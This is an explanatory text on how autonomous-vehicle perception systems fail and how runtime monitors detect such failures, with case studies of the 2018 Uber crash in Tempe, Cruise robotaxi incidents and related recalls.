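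In all three rows of the table, the detector misses 20 of 150 frames, a detection rate of 87% if it makes no other errors. The rate alone can't show whether the car will crash. If the detector had an independent 13% chance of missing each frame, the chance of missing 20 particular frames in a row would be about 3 in a billion billion. But errors in successive frames are rarely independent, because each frame shows nearly the same object in the same light. A prior mismatch is especially likely to persist because the unusual object causing it stays in view. Random sensor noise, by contrast, changes from frame to frame, and tracking software can bridge the short gaps it leaves by retaining an object for a few frames.

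The limit of 19 frames depends on the simplifying assumptions that the car reacts instantly and measures speed and distance perfectly whenever it detects the vehicle. Czarnecki and Kuwajima can trace errors backwards only through conventional software, because nobody can calculate in advance which images will make a neural network miss a van. They propose estimating the probability of dangerous runs by testing the detector in each set of conditions, so the estimate is only as good as the coverage of the test data.

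### How a car detects a failing sensor

A car on the road has no ground truth, so it has to look for signs that its own perception is wrong. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, combine three kinds of check:

- **Self-tests** check one output by itself. If the lidar software calculates that the car has moved further between two scans than any car could, the calculation is wrong.
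- **Comparisons between sensors** look for disagreement. If the camera reports two obstacles and the lidar reports three in the area that both cover, at least one of them is wrong.
- **Comparisons over time** look for impossible changes. An obstacle shouldn't vanish while it is still within a sensor's field of view.

Antonante and colleagues use "fault" broadly, to include cases where a neural network runs correctly but misjudges an unfamiliar image. Their method can therefore locate an error without showing whether a prior caused it.

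A failed comparison between two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong, so the monitor has to combine several comparisons. Suppose the camera disagrees with both the lidar and the radar, which agree with each other. One deterministic method looks for the smallest set of faults that explains all the results, which here is a fault in the camera alone. But if a comparison can pass when both outputs are wrong, the monitor is guaranteed to identify the faults only when they affect fewer than half of the outputs, which means at most one of the three here.

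The team tested their monitors on Apollo, Baidu's driving software. Eighteen tests compared six pairs of outputs for missing or phantom obstacles, position differences of at least 2.5 metres, and mismatched object classes. In realistic scenarios, the monitors gave enough warning to stop the car before an accident, and they usually ran in under five milliseconds. Adding comparisons over time helped slightly. The experiments used a simulator, which supplies the true positions of obstacles. Measuring how often the monitors are right on real driving data would require another source of ground truth.

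### When the sensors agree on a wrong answer

Comparing sensors works well if they fail for different reasons. Suppose the camera, lidar and radar are each wrong in 1% of scenes, independently, and the camera disagrees with the other two. The camera is the only one wrong in about 0.98% of scenes, and the lidar and radar are both wrong while the camera is right in about 0.01%. Even if the lidar and radar always made the same error when both were wrong, the camera would be 99 times as likely to be wrong as the other two. But if a shared cause made the lidar and radar wrong together in 1% of scenes, the two explanations would be about equally likely, and a car that followed the majority would be wrong in about half of these disagreements.

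A shared prior can cause two detectors to make the same error. Antonante and colleagues note that if two classifiers trained on similar data give the same wrong label, comparing them can't reveal the error. A camera and a lidar work on different physical principles, but their detectors may be trained on recordings of the same streets, labelled by the same annotators. Having both sensors protects against glare or a dirty lens, but offers much less protection if neither detector was trained on examples of people pushing bicycles.

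The mathematics of a monitor can make this worse. One of the team's models gives the probability that a comparison passes as

$$P(\text{pass}) = \prod_i (1 - p_d)^{f_i}(1 - p_a)^{1 - f_i}$$

where $f_i$ is 1 if output $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right, $p_d$ is the chance that the test notices an error, and $p_a$ is the chance of a false alarm. With $p_d = 90\%$ and $p_a = 5\%$, the test passes 90% of the time when both outputs are right, 9.5% when one is wrong and only 1% when both are wrong. For two detectors with the same prior, that last figure should be close to 100%. A monitor using this formula would treat their agreement as strong evidence that both were right. Another of the team's models avoids the problem by allowing either result when every output is wrong.

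### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with an operator on board to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that the car's system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly predicted her path. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* sets out what the system recorded:

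| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
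| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's path |

The evidence suggests that the system did not malfunction. It reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, its sensors had last been calibrated five days earlier, and investigators found no relevant mechanical defects. In the terms of ISO 21448, published four years later, the crash involved several functional insufficiencies.

The unstable classification was a performance insufficiency. The detector may have been unable to recognise a person beside a bicycle, or it may have learned to associate bicycles with riders. To tell which, testers would need to examine the training data or run the detector on the same person with and without the bicycle.

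The software also discarded an object's tracking history whenever its classification changed, so each change removed the evidence that the woman was moving across the road. This rule was a fault, even though the software worked as its designers intended, because no reasonable expectation about traffic explains it.

Another rule assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along it. Engineers wrote this prior into the design, and it was wrong for a bicycle that someone was pushing across the lanes. It would have been right for almost everything else on that road, which carried about 16,800 northbound vehicles a day. A later 24-hour count found 66 pedestrians along the same stretch, though a nearby concert had probably raised the number. But the median had brick paths that looked like a walkway, so it was foreseeable that someone would cross there.

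The system also gave pedestrians away from a crosswalk no explicit goal, meaning no assumed destination or direction. This rule can't explain the predictions in the table, because the system classified the woman only as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the system had determined that a collision was imminent and that it couldn't avoid one within its braking limits of 7 m/s² for deceleration and 5 m/s² per second for change in deceleration. Within those limits, a car needs about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph. At that speed, this car covered 42 metres in a little over two seconds. It still had just enough room to stop at 2.5 seconds before impact, when the system classified the woman as a cyclist in the next lane.

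Even in an emergency, the system withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that, if full braking couldn't prevent the collision, the car would sound a warning and slow gradually. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. This decision depended on how serious different errors would be, which is hard to infer from a system's behaviour alone, but the investigators could ask the company for its reasons.

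The human operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about 6 seconds to about 1 second before the crash. In its *Highway Accident Report*, the NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and found that Uber's inadequate safety culture had contributed to her distraction. The official cause of a crash can therefore be quite different from the cause of the perception error.

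Comparing classifications over time might have given an early warning, since the lidar's classification first changed 4.2 seconds before impact. Comparing sensors might not have helped at that moment, because the lidar's new classification, "vehicle", matched the radar's earlier wrong one. The car would also have needed to respond to a warning, and Antonante and colleagues leave open what a car should do when a monitor finds a fault.

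After the crash, Uber changed how the software used tracking history and allowed it to brake to reduce the force of a collision. Fortune (2019) reported Uber's claim that the new software would have identified the woman and started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact. If so, the sensors had provided enough information. But Uber had made many changes, so the result doesn't show which ones mattered. A controlled comparison would replay the recording with one change at a time, for example by making the software keep the tracking history without changing its assumption about lanes.

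### The back half of a bus

In 2023 a robotaxi operated by Cruise ran into the back of an articulated bus, which has a joint in the middle. According to Koopman and Widen, the robotaxi had detected both halves, but its tracking system followed the front half and ignored the back. A sensor malfunction is therefore unlikely to have caused the crash.

The tracker may have assumed that a vehicle moves as a single rigid body. That is true of most vehicles but not of an articulated bus, so the error would be a prior mismatch. However, a software bug that wrongly merged two detections could also have caused the crash. Engineers could investigate by testing the tracker on other articulated buses and on lorries pulling trailers. A rigid-body assumption should cause similar errors with many vehicles that bend, whereas a bug might appear only with a particular sequence of detections. Cruise recalled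 its software after the crash, but a recall can correct dangerous behaviour without establishing its cause.

Koopman and Widen also describe a robotaxi that hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of the person, and then pulled over, dragging the pedestrian underneath. A check for vanishing obstacles might have missed this, because it exempts objects that leave the sensors' view, as a person under a car may. The specification was also inadequate if it allowed the car to move before locating someone it had just hit. The company presented the crash as an unforeseeable freak event, but Koopman and Widen consider it highly problematic to move a car in that situation.

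### Recalls without a known perception error

Some recalls involve no perception error. One driving system rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph because its developers had programmed it to. The car would have broken the law even if its cameras had recognised every sign correctly. The only problem was an insufficiency of specification, which no test of the vision system would have found.

Regulators can identify a dangerous pattern without finding one technical cause. Koopman and Widen describe an investigation into a driver-assistance system whose users had collided with emergency vehicles at least 14 times, causing 15 injuries and one death. The eventual recall addressed two weaknesses common to the crashes. The system let people use it outside the conditions it was designed for, and it did too little to keep drivers attentive. The recall didn't identify a specific defect that engineers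 could reproduce.

Those crashes could have involved a prior that stationary objects on a fast road are rarely obstacles, an inability to recognise vehicles behind flashing lights, or drivers who ignored warnings. Fourteen crashes are too few to separate these causes if the road, the lighting and the driver's behaviour differ each time. Investigators also can't calculate an error rate from crashes alone. They would need logs from uneventful drives to count how often the same system approached a parked emergency vehicle and stopped safely.
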